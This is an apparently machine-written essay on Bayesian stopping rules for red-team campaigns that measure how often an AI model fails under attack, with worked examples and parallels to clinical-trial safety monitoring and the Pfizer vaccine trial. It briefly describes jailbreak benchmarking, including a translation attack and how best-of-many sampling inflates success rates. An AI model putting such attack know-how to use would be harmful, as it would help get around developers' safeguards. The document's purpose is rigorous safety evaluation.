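# Bayesian stopping rules for red-team campaigns and the effect of optional stopping on error rates

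## Red-team campaigns, failure rates and the two ways to stop wrongly

In red teaming, people or programs attack an AI model, for example by trying to talk it into giving instructions for a crime, so that its developer learns of weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether the testers keep attacking or stop with a verdict on how often the model fails. The rule is Bayesian if it uses probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the testers update as results come in. Statisticians developed rules of this kind for clinical trials, where doctors want to abandon a harmful treatment as soon as the data allow. In both settings, repeatedly checking the results and stopping once they look decisive creates many opportunities for a wrong verdict by chance. Statisticians call this practice optional stopping and have disagreed for decades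 about how much it harms a Bayesian analysis.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses "campaign" for a scoped effort to test one model, system or area of concern. The organisers choose the testers, the threats to consider and the version of the model, provide instructions and an interface, and turn the findings into evaluations. Testers may write the attacks by hand, generate them with programs, or combine the two.

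Red teaming takes a lot of work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers, according to the technology outlet VentureBeat. Automated campaigns rely on large numbers of attempts instead of hours of human work. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful aims, against three Anthropic models. It counted an apparent success only if at least four of five other AI models agreed. Stopping early saves some of this effort. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, says the main advantage of sequential testing is directing effort to where it can still change the result, and adds that early stopping is reliable only under a valid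 sequential rule.

Stopping rules matter when the aim of a red-team campaign is to measure a failure rate. Many campaigns look for new kinds of failure instead, and their organisers may want only a single vivid example. A campaign that measures a rate is a sequence of attempts. Each attempt consists of one attack on the model and one response, which a judge (a person or a program) labels as a failure or not. After *n* attempts, the record holds *k* failures.

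### What the failure rate is a rate of

The failure rate, written *p*, is the probability that an attempt drawn in a stated way makes the model fail. It depends on the model and its settings, the attack procedure, the way prompts are drawn, and the criterion for success. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat under study or the sampling changes the rate measured for the same model.

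Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a published attack success rate is an estimate, and that it is meaningful only if the study defines what is being estimated. The definition needs a success criterion, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the resources the attacker may use. It also needs a rule for combining several tries at the same request. Published studies often leave this rule vague.

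Their main example is an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established rival called GCG. The rival got one response per request, after 500 steps spent optimising a string of text to append to it. The new method got 392 responses per request (eight from each of 49 settings of the model's text generator) and scored a success if the best of them passed. If each try has probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

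1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

and for *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392 this comes to 98%. A request that works once in a hundred tries is therefore almost sure to count as a success for one method and almost sure to count as a failure for the other. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 across nearly all settings. What climbed was the rate for the best of 49. They also sent plain requests, with no attack at all, 50 times each to the smaller model at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A benchmark of 17 elaborate attacks had reported 88% for the best of them on that model, though with a different judge.

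The success criterion can change the figure even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack, which translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that only searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time under a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 responses that the researchers read from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. Changing the number of responses and the layout of the attacker's search also turned one attack's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, likewise found that success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker was allowed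 to do.

Such gaps appear in developers' own figures. For Anthropic's model Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Whether the model meets a limit of 1% depends on the unit. It perhaps meets the limit on the first figure and apparently exceeds it on the second. But if all 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 2.0% after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, well under the limit. Here the unit is the single attempt, and the rate holds only for attempts drawn in the stated way. Applying it to real use also requires assuming that the test prompts resemble what real attackers will send.

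### Alarm and clearance

The limit is the highest acceptable failure rate. A campaign can stop with either an alarm, the verdict that the failure rate is above the limit, or a clearance, the verdict that it is below. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the true rate is at or below the limit, and a false clearance is a clearance given when the true rate is at or above it. Either verdict is an error when the true rate is exactly at the limit, which makes that rate a natural place to test a stopping rule.

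A false alarm delays the developer's release and leads to engineering work on a weakness that was within the acceptable limit. It also affects users if the extra safeguards make the model refuse harmless requests. A false clearance mostly harms people who had no part in the campaign. Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer clears a model whose true failure rate is 3%. An attacker with ten independent tries then has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for a model at the limit.

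Kaur uses these losses to derive how sure a developer should be that a model is safe before deploying it. Let *L* be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Deployment has the lower expected loss when the odds that the model is unsafe, given the data, are at most 1 to *L*. A developer who clears models at 95% certainty accepts odds of 1 to 19, and so acts as if an unsafe deployment were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A developer who sets *L* at 100 should require just over 99% certainty. The usual 95% threshold is a convention, and it looks lenient for severe harms.

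### The parallel with safety monitoring in trials

The parts of a campaign correspond closely to those of a trial in which doctors watch for side effects.

| Campaign | Trial |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Patient treated |
| Failure | Toxic event |
| Judge | Clinician who grades the event |
| Limit | Highest tolerable toxicity rate |
| Alarm | Stopping because the treatment is too toxic |
| Clearance | Stopping because the treatment is tolerable |

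Chouldechova and colleagues draw a different medical parallel, with an efficacy trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, and the researchers ask whether the new treatment is better. This parallel suits their subject, comparisons between attacks and between models. A campaign that tests against a fixed limit has only one group. It counts how often an unwanted yes-or-no event occurs and compares that rate with the limit, as safety monitors do in a trial where every patient gets the same drug.

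Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, describes how oncology trials set a stopping rule for toxicity. The physicians name the highest acceptable toxicity rate, and the trial stops giving a treatment when the probability that its true rate exceeds this limit, given the data, passes a cutoff, usually between 0.80 and 0.95. In a cell therapy trial, the limit was 30% and the cutoff 0.90, with checks after 4, 8 and 12 patients on each dose. This meant stopping at 3 toxic events in 4 patients, 5 in 8, or 6 in 12. A brain tumour trial, *Molecularly matched targeted therapies plus radiotherapy in glioblastoma*, also had a limit of 30% and planned to suspend recruitment when the probability of a toxicity rate that high exceeded 0.95.

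A stopping rule uses the data so far to determine whether to stop or continue. Each check before the planned end is an interim look. Statisticians judge a design by its operating characteristics, meaning how often it reaches right and wrong verdicts, and how long it takes, under stated assumptions. For the cell therapy rule, Thall reports that the trial would stop early with probability 0.86 if the dose's true toxicity rate were 60%. If the rate were exactly 30%, the limit, the trial would still stop early with probability 0.16, so a cutoff of 90% did not keep false alarms to 10%.

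That 0.16 is a type I error rate, the probability of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true. Designers can set a ceiling on this rate. *Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* describes a trial with planned looks at the data after 12, 24 and 36 patients. The investigators chose the event counts for stopping so that the overall type I error rate was at most 0.05.

The mistake that "type I error" refers to depends on the hypothesis under test. In *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013), it means finding a safety problem where none exists. In a worked example from *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* (Lee, 2024), the hypothesis is that a medical device harms at least 12% of patients, so a type I error means declaring a dangerous device safe. Calling the first mistake a "false alarm" and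 the second a "false clearance" avoids the confusion.

Red-team campaigns differ most from clinical trials when it comes to stopping early because the results look safe. Yao and colleagues note that boundaries for stopping a trial on these grounds are usually irrelevant and that monitors can ignore them. The trial has to continue anyway to find out whether the drug works. A red-team campaign that tests a failure rate against a limit has no such second purpose, and a developer whose model is safe wants to find that out early.

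A rare trial with rules for stopping both for harm and for benefit suggests how much harder it is to stop for benefit. Its investigators withdrew the drug eculizumab from patients with a rare kidney disease and counted the harmful events that followed. *Eculizumab withdrawal and monitoring in atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome (SETS aHUS)* gives the two event rates they compared, 6% as on standard care and 12% as the worse alternative. They would stop for harm if the probability of the worse alternative rose above 0.80, and for benefit if it fell below 0.05. The trial's protocol, *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal*, lists how often this design would stop with at most 30 patients. At a true event rate of 30%, it stopped for harm with probability 0.98. Its probability of stopping for benefit was zero at every rate listed, from 6% up. Yet at 6% there is a 21% chance of seeing no events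 in the first 25 patients, so even that result could not have triggered the benefit rule at that point. When events are rare, seeing none is weak evidence that the rate is low. A red-team campaign with a failure limit of 1%, six times lower than the trial's 6%, will need hundreds of attempts, which it can run.

### From prior to posterior

The probabilities in these rules come from Bayes' theorem. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate *p* before seeing the data. The tester then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of *p*, and rescales the result so that it totals 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution over *p* after seeing the data.

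For yes-or-no events the usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, because the multiplication then becomes addition. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The likelihood of *k* failures in *n* independent attempts is proportional to *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). The product has the same form as the prior, with new exponents:

Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

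Lee interprets *a* and *b* as the numbers of hypothetical patients with and without the event that the statistician includes before the trial begins. In a red-team campaign, they are the numbers of hypothetical failures and non-failures. The posterior mean, (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), lies between the prior mean and the observed proportion, and moves toward the observed proportion as attempts accumulate. Updating after every attempt gives the same posterior as updating once at the end.

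The choice of prior can greatly change the error rate. In Lee's example, the rule declares the device safe when the posterior probability of a rate below 12% exceeds 97.5%. With 100 patients and a true rate of exactly 12%, it wrongly declares the device safe 1.5% of the time under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, and 7.6% of the time under the optimistic prior Beta(0.8, 16).

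The update also assumes that every attempt has the same failure probability, that attempts are independent, and that the labels are correct. A model is misspecified when its assumptions do not match how the data arise. This can happen in many ways in red teaming. For example, judges mislabel responses, and attackers use what they learn from one attempt to choose the next.

### The running example

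We can compare the rules on one campaign, in which the limit on the failure rate is 1% and the testers can make at most 1,000 attempts. In each attempt, they draw a request at random from a fixed pool, apply a fixed attack, take one response and have one judge label it against a written criterion. They raise the alarm when the posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1% reaches 95%, and clear the model when the posterior probability that it is below 1% reaches 95%.

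With a limit this low, the prior needs more thought than in most trials. Under the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1% is 99% before the first attempt, so the rule would raise the alarm with no data. The protocol of a multiple sclerosis trial, *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, combined the same prior with a 4% limit and an alert at 90%. Its starting probability of 96% was therefore already above the alert threshold, though its table of alerts begins only at two events in 13 patients.

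A common recipe for small trials, which Thall recommends, is to choose *a* and *b* so that they sum to 1 and the prior mean equals the rate experts expect. With an expected rate of 1%, that gives Beta(0.01, 0.99), which puts 95.5% of its probability below the limit and would clear the model before any attacks were run. Neither prior is unreasonable at the toxicity rates of 20% or 30% that are common in oncology, but at 1% both determine the decision before there is any data.

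The running example therefore starts from a Beta(1, 69) prior, which is equivalent to one failure in 70 hypothetical attempts and puts half its probability on each side of the limit. After 100 real attempts, the posterior is as follows.

| Failures in 100 attempts | Posterior | Probability that the rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 169) | 18% |
| 1 | Beta(2, 168) | 50% |
| 2 | Beta(3, 167) | 76% |
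| 3 | Beta(4, 166) | 91% |
| 4 | Beta(5, 165) | 97% |

Four failures are enough for an alarm at this look, while a perfect record is still far from a clearance.

A second standard of proof, used alongside the 95% standard, is evidence of 20 to 1. In its Bayesian form, this requires a Bayes factor of at least 20, meaning that the data are at least 20 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, with each probability averaged over that hypothesis's share of the prior. From even odds, a Bayes factor of 19 gives a posterior probability of exactly 95%, so the two standards nearly coincide under this prior, though they can differ widely under a lopsided one.

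The campaign stops at attempt 1,000 if it has reached neither verdict. That outcome counts as neither a false alarm nor a false clearance, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

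## Stopping when a posterior probability crosses a threshold

A posterior-probability rule turns Bayesian updating into a procedure that testers can fix in advance.

1. Before the first attempt, the testers write down the limit, a prior, two thresholds, the points at which they will look at the results, and the maximum number of attempts.
2. At each look they count the failures so far and update the prior.
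3. They compute *P*, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above the limit.
4. If *P* is at least 95%, they stop with an alarm. If it is at most 5%, they stop with a clearance. Otherwise they continue to the next look.
5. At the maximum they stop, with or without a verdict.

The number of earlier looks does not change *P*, but it does affect how often the rule reaches a wrong conclusion. In an example from *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021), looking after each of 1,000 patients instead of once at the end raises the type I error rate of a 95% rule from 5% to 39%.

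### Origins in single-arm trials

Peter Thall and Richard Simon proposed the rule in 1994, in *Practical Bayesian guidelines for phase IIB clinical trials*. A phase IIB trial usually gives every patient the new treatment to decide whether it is promising enough for a large randomised trial. The results are compared with past data on the standard treatment. Thall and Simon objected that trial designers rarely stated how uncertain those data were. They therefore put a prior on the standard treatment's response rate. They also set a target improvement and bounds on the number of patients.

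A companion paper, *A Bayesian approach to establishing sample size and monitoring criteria* (1994), summarises the procedure. The trial continues until there is a high posterior probability that the new treatment is promising, or that it is not, or until the trial reaches its maximum size. The designers check how the rule behaves at several fixed values of the true response rate. Thall, Simon and Estey (1995) extended the method to trials that monitor good and bad outcomes together, with a stopping boundary for each, so a treatment can fail because too few patients respond or because too many suffer side effects. The toxicity rules in today's oncology trials work in the same way.

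Many later designs replace the uncertain comparison with a fixed number. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* describes the usual version, in which the target is the historical response rate of the standard treatment, sometimes plus a minimum worthwhile improvement. A red-team campaign with a 1% limit fits this version because the developer chooses the limit rather than estimating it. The original version would fit better if a new model were required to fail no more often than its predecessor, because the predecessor's failure rate is uncertain.

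### The alarm boundary in the running example

For the 1% limit, the testers can work out before the campaign how many failures will trigger an alarm at each look. The calculation uses the fact that, when *a* and *b* are whole numbers, the probability that a Beta(*a*, *b*) variable exceeds *x* equals the probability that a binomial variable with *a* + *b* − 1 trials and success probability *x* is at most *a* − 1.

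Take the prior Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of exactly 1% and puts 37% of its probability above the limit. It is a little more favourable to the model than Beta(1, 69), which splits its probability evenly. After *k* failures in *n* attempts the posterior is Beta(1 + *k*, 99 + *n* − *k*), so

*P* = Pr(at most *k* failures in *n* + 99 attempts, if each fails with probability 1%).

The alarm sounds when *P* reaches 95%. Two failures are never enough, because *P* is only about 92% even if the first two attempts both fail. Three failures trigger an alarm if they come within the first 38 attempts, four within the first 99, five within 163, six within 230 and seven within 300. With four failures, *P* is just over 95% after 99 attempts and 94.9% after 100.

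The table shows the smallest number of failures that triggers an alarm under this prior, under Beta(1, 69) and under the flat prior Beta(1, 1).

| Attempts so far | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 69) | Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 300 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

Under Beta(1, 99), the observed failure rate needed for an alarm falls from 30% at attempt 10 to 5% at attempt 100 and 1.7% at attempt 1,000. Early on, only a flagrantly unsafe model can fail often enough to be caught. (The same prior gives a clearance after 200 attempts without a failure.)

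Under the flat prior, *P* meets the alarm threshold before any data are collected and still meets it after four successful defences in a row, when *P* is 95.1%.

An obvious repair is to forbid any look before attempt 10. Ten attempts without a failure bring *P* down to 90%, and the campaign continues. But a single failure anywhere in the first 34 attempts still triggers an alarm, either at the first look or as soon as the failure occurs. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 34 attempts is

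1 − 0.99^34 = 29%.

Under the flat prior, nearly a third of campaigns against a model at the 1% limit would end in a false alarm within 34 attempts. Under Beta(1, 99), only 0.5% would, because an alarm that early requires three failures. With the flat prior, even a model with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would cause a false alarm in 3% of campaigns by then.

A flat prior is harmless in many trials. *The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial* describes a trial with at least 250 patients per group, in which the prior was equivalent to two hypothetical patients and contributed less than 1% of the information. In a red-team campaign, the same prior is equivalent to one failure and one non-failure, a failure rate of 50%. The hypothetical failure has a large effect on the posterior when the limit is one failure in a hundred.

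By attempt 1,000, the planned end, the flat prior and Beta(1, 99) differ by only two failures, 15 against 17. The choice of prior still matters because a stopping rule also acts on the first few dozen results, when the prior outweighs the data.

### How losses set the threshold

Losses can set the threshold for an alarm, as they do for deployment in Kaur's calculation. Suppose the testers must choose between raising an alarm and not raising one. Let *A* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from failing to raise an alarm when the rate really is above the limit. The expected loss from an alarm is *A*(1 − *P*), and the expected loss from silence is *M* × *P*. The alarm is the better choice when

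*P* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Zhou and Ji derive the same formula for trials that stop when a drug appears to work, with the loss from approving a useless drug in place of *A*. The lowest cutoff common in toxicity monitoring, 0.80, corresponds to treating a false alarm as 4 times as bad as a missed one.

For a dangerous kind of failure, a ratio of 19 to 1 seems reversed. A developer who thinks a missed alarm is four times as bad as a false one should raise the alarm once the posterior probability reaches 20%. Greater harm therefore lowers the threshold for an alarm and raises Kaur's threshold for a clearance.

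The running example uses 95% for both thresholds, which is consistent only if the testers can also withhold a verdict for now. If they had to choose between two final verdicts, a single pair of losses would give a single dividing line. Suppose the loss from either kind of wrong verdict is 20 times the loss from withholding one. An alarm then has a lower expected loss than withholding when the chance that it is false is below 1 in 20, which means a *P* above 95%, and a clearance has a lower expected loss than withholding when *P* is below 5%.

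### Predicting the final verdict

A different kind of rule uses the predictive probability, which is the probability that the full data will meet the criterion for a verdict. At each look, the testers compute it by averaging over every possible number of further failures, weighting each by its probability under the posterior.

The predictive probability can differ a good deal from *P*. Suppose the testers have seen 10 failures in 500 attempts, starting from Beta(1, 99). The posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1% is 96%, enough for an alarm. An alarm at attempt 1,000, however, requires at least 17 failures in total, so the second half must produce at least seven more. The posterior is now Beta(11, 589), with a mean of 1.8%, and the predictive probability of at least seven more failures is 73%. A rule that required 90% would keep the campaign going. The rate is very probably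 above 1%, but perhaps only just above, and then the second half could easily produce fewer failures than the first.

Zhou and Ji note that the predictive and posterior probabilities would be equal if an infinite amount of data remained, because the truth would then be known at the final analysis. In practice, the predictive probability usually starts close to the posterior probability and moves toward 0 or 1 as the trial nears its end.

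A predictive-probability rule is mainly used to abandon studies that are unlikely to reach a conclusion, which trial statisticians call stopping for futility. Suppose a campaign has 11 failures after 900 attempts. It can no longer reach a clearance at attempt 1,000, and an alarm there would require six more failures in the last 100 attempts, which has a predictive probability of 0.3%. The testers can stop and report that the result is inconclusive. Under a posterior-probability rule, they would have to continue, because *P* is far from both thresholds.

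*Outcomes from a mechanistic biomarker multi-arm and randomised study of liposomal MTP-PE* describes a bone cancer trial in which one arm could stop early with either a positive or a negative result. The investigators planned an interim analysis after 7 of 18 patients, and would stop if the predictive probability of success was below 10% or above 90%. Success meant a 90% posterior probability that more than a tenth of patients respond, which requires four responses in 18. Under the trial's very weak prior, the interim rule means stopping with a negative result after no responses in seven patients, stopping with a positive result after three or more, and continuing after one or two.

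A trial can also use both kinds of probability. In *ACTIV-6*, a trial of existing medicines for COVID-19, interim analyses were planned at 300, 600 and 900 participants. The guideline for efficacy was a posterior probability above 0.95, and the guideline for futility was a predictive probability below 0.05 that the drug would prove effective at 1,200 participants.

A stopping rule can also use the predicted result of a different study. In the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, a drug moves on when it has an 85% predictive probability of succeeding in a later 300-patient trial, and the investigators drop it if that probability falls below 10% for every group of patients under study (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). A developer could likewise end an internal campaign once the model seems likely to pass an outside evaluator's test, provided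 the developer knows how the evaluator samples attacks.

### Stopping when more data cost too much

Neither kind of probability includes the resources an attempt uses, but a decision-theoretic rule counts them as a loss. At each look, the testers compare the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing. The loss from continuing is the loss from running the next batch of attempts plus the loss they expect after seeing its results. They stop when continuing no longer has the lower expected loss.

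The value of the next batch is hard to calculate because it depends on what the testers will do afterwards, which depends on the batch after it. The standard solution is backward induction, which starts from the last look. The statistician lists every result possible at that look and finds the best verdict for each. At the look before, the statistician averages the loss from continuing over the possible final results, then works back to the present in the same way. For a campaign that only counts failures, the lists are short enough for an ordinary computer to handle.

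Zhou and Ji give an example in which two investigators have the same data and the same prior but reach opposite decisions. Their trial can enrol up to 400 patients, and each patient adds a loss of one unit. Wrongly declaring that the drug works carries a loss of 7,600 units, and missing a drug that works carries a loss of 400, a ratio of 19 to 1. After 200 patients, the posterior probability that the drug works is 96%. An investigator with no further interim look planned should stop and declare success. One with another look planned at 300 patients should continue, because they could enrol 100 more patients and then stop, without committing to all 200. Both would stop under a posterior-probability rule with a threshold of 95%.

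For the campaign with 11 failures in 900 attempts, the last 100 attempts have a 0.3% chance of producing an alarm. If only a final alarm would change what the developer does, those attempts are worth running only if an alarm would save the developer at least 380 times their cost.

Decision-theoretic rules are the most complete of the three and the hardest to specify. A developer can measure an attempt in computing time or experts' wages, but expressing the harm from a false clearance in the same units is much harder. Clinical statisticians face the same problem, and Zhou and Ji cite an earlier argument that the consequences of stopping a large trial are too uncertain for its designers to assign them meaningful values.

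### The BNT162b2 vaccine trial

The main trial of BNT162b2, the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, used the best-known Bayesian stopping rule. Of about 44,000 participants, half received the vaccine and half received a placebo. The trial had to show that vaccine efficacy, the proportion by which the vaccine lowers the rate of illness, was above 30%.

The statisticians reduced this to a problem with a single unknown probability. They looked only at people who fell ill and recorded whether each had received the vaccine, rather than following a failure rate per participant. Let *θ* be the probability that a person who fell ill had been vaccinated. With groups of equal size, *θ* is 0.5 for a useless vaccine and 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, for one with 30% efficacy. In red-team terms, each case corresponds to an attempt, each case in a vaccinated person to a failure, and declaring the vaccine effective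 to a clearance.

Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001* specifies a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior for *θ*, with a mean equal to the value of *θ* at 30% efficacy. The protocol calls this centre pessimistic, though the prior still gives a 54% probability to an efficacy above 30%. The statisticians planned interim looks after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis after 164. They would declare success if the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% exceeded 99.5% at an interim look or 98.6% at the final analysis. At the first three looks, they could also stop for futility if the predictive probability of eventual success was below 5%. Like the testers in the running example, they could convert these rules into counts beforehand.

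| Total cases | Success if vaccinated cases are at most | Futility if vaccinated cases are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 15 |
| 62 | 15 | 26 |
| 92 | 25 | 35 |
| 120 | 35 | no futility check |
| 164 | 53 | final analysis |

Pfizer's statisticians chose the thresholds to keep the type I error rate across all looks at or below 2.5%, rather than deriving them from losses. Interpreted as loss ratios, the thresholds would imply that a false declaration of success is 199 times as bad as a missed one at an interim look and 70 times as bad at the end. According to the protocol, the probability of declaring success is 2.1% if the true efficacy is exactly 30%, 44% if it is 50%, and 87% if it is 60%. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that discusses posterior-probability criteria of this form. Ji reports that the guidance lets companies set the threshold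 from error rates or, if the agency agrees, from other measures such as the probability of a correct decision.

After discussions with the FDA, the companies dropped the planned look at 32 cases. Infections were then rising so fast that the look planned for 62 cases took place after 94, according to the *Summary of Clinical Efficacy* (2021), which the companies later filed with the agency. A company spokesperson told Reynald Castaneda of Clinical Trials Arena that the nearest threshold in the protocol was the one for 92 cases, which required an observed efficacy of at least 62.7%. Pfizer (2020) announced on 9 November that the observed efficacy was above 90%. That implies that at most about eight of the 94 cases were in vaccinated people, whereas the plan would have accepted 25 of 92.

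The protocol made the boundaries non-binding, and the companies kept collecting data on safety and their other questions after the trial crossed the threshold. Nine days later, Pfizer reported a final efficacy of 95%, based on 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. A red-team campaign can likewise report a result without stopping. Its organisers might raise an alarm at attempt 99 so that engineers can start work, and continue the attacks to learn which requests succeed.

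In *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, Ji and Yuan (2026) reconstructed the statistical model, which they say neither the protocol nor the main publication described in detail. They criticise the publication for leaving the posterior probabilities out of its main results and for calling a Bayesian interval a confidence interval. They calculate a 98% probability that the efficacy exceeded 90%, which is far more informative than the near-certainty that it exceeded 30%.

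Statisticians still argue about the prior. Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, disputes Stephen Senn's analysis on this point among others. The prior had a tiny practical effect. When Ji and Yuan gave it a tenth of its original weight, the estimated efficacy moved from 94.6% to 95.0%. The original prior carried the weight of fewer than two cases, about the same as the flat prior that causes the problem in the red-team example. It did no harm in the trial because the dividing line, a *θ* of 0.41, lay near the middle of the scale, and because the first planned look came only after 32 cases.

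## Three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods allow optional stopping

Pfizer's statisticians set their thresholds to account for every planned look at the data. Many Bayesians consider such adjustments unnecessary. In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote that researchers may collect data until they have proved or disproved a point, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

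Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) point out in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that authors mean different things when they say Bayesian methods allow optional stopping. Some mean that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. Others mean that a hypothesis with posterior odds of 19 to 1 is true 19 times out of 20, on average over the prior. A third group means that the false positive rate stays below a fixed limit however often the researcher checks the data. Each claim has a short proof, but the proofs need different assumptions.

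### The same data give the same posterior

Suppose two teams test the same model, both starting from the Beta(1, 99) prior. One team plans exactly 99 attempts, and the other plans to stop at the fourth failure. Both see their fourth failure on attempt 99. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of either sequence of results is *p*^4 (1 − *p*)^95, so both teams reach the posterior Beta(5, 194). That posterior gives a probability of just over 95% that the failure rate is above 1%, and both teams raise the alarm.

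Other statistics do depend on the plan. The unbiased estimate, whose average over many repetitions of the campaign equals the true rate, is 4/99 for the first team and 3/98 for the second.

The general proof takes two steps. Let *x* be the sequence of results up to attempt *n*, where the campaign stopped.

1. The stopping rule uses only the results, so anyone who knows *x* also knows that the campaign stopped at *n*. Under either hypothesis, the probability of "*x*, and stopping at *n*" is therefore just the probability of *x*.
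2. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by Pr(*x* | H1) / Pr(*x* | H0). The stopping rule does not appear in this expression.

A rule that stops at random, with a probability that depends on the results so far, does not change the Bayes factor, because it multiplies the probability of the data by the same amount under both hypotheses and that amount cancels. In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) conclude that a researcher who stops when the results look good, and tells nobody, cannot mislead a reader who relies on the Bayes factor.

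The proof requires that the failure rate affect the decision to stop only through the recorded results. Zhou and Ji give an example of a trial that breaks this condition, in which investigators run an interim analysis because another trial has found that the treatment works. A red-team campaign could break it in the same way if the organisers stopped because outsiders had published a successful attack. Such an attack is more likely against a weak model, so stopping would itself be evidence about the failure rate.

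### The likelihood principle and its critics

The stopping rule principle is the idea that the stopping rule should not affect the conclusions. Hendriksen and colleagues trace it to George Barnard's work in the 1940s. It follows from the broader likelihood principle. Under that principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function, and two likelihood functions that differ only by a constant factor carry the same evidence. Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle in 1962 from two others that most statisticians accepted, although statisticians still dispute his proof.

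Donald Berry illustrated the likelihood principle with an example, which Zhou and Ji retell, of two investigators who report the same data from 200 patients, with a test statistic of 1.75. One planned to stop there, so the cutoff for significance is 1.645 and the drug appears to work. The other planned to enrol 200 more patients unless the statistic exceeded 1.88, and so cannot claim significance. According to the likelihood principle, the data provide the same evidence about the drug under either plan.

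Peter Armitage, a pioneer of sequential trials, agreed in a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. He was thinking of an investigator who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on the blog Error Statistics, similarly argues that a researcher who may keep trying until the data contradict a hypothesis has not tested it stringently.

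Part of the disagreement is about whether a stopping rule concerns evidence or decisions. Zhou and Ji accept that the likelihood principle applies to evidence, but argue that it gives little guidance on how well a decision procedure performs overall. A regulator who judges many drugs by the same procedure can reasonably ask how often it leads to the approval of useless ones. A developer who applies one stopping rule to every new model is in the same position.

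### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Testers who can stop whenever they like might be able to continue until the posterior supports the verdict they want, which statisticians call sampling to a foregone conclusion. Berry replied that, for someone who believes the prior, the posterior probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

In the running example, which starts from a Beta(1, 69) prior, the probability *P* that the failure rate is above 1% is 90.9% after 3 failures in 100 attempts. The next attempt has a 4/170, or 2.4%, chance of producing a failure, which would raise *P* to 97.1%. Otherwise, *P* falls to 90.8%. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 90.9%, so the testers cannot expect to raise *P* by continuing.

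The same property limits how often *P* can reach a threshold. If a tester starts at 50%, the chance of ever reaching 95% is at most 50/95, or about 53%, however long the campaign lasts. If the chance were higher, *P* would average more than 50% when the tester reached the threshold or gave up.

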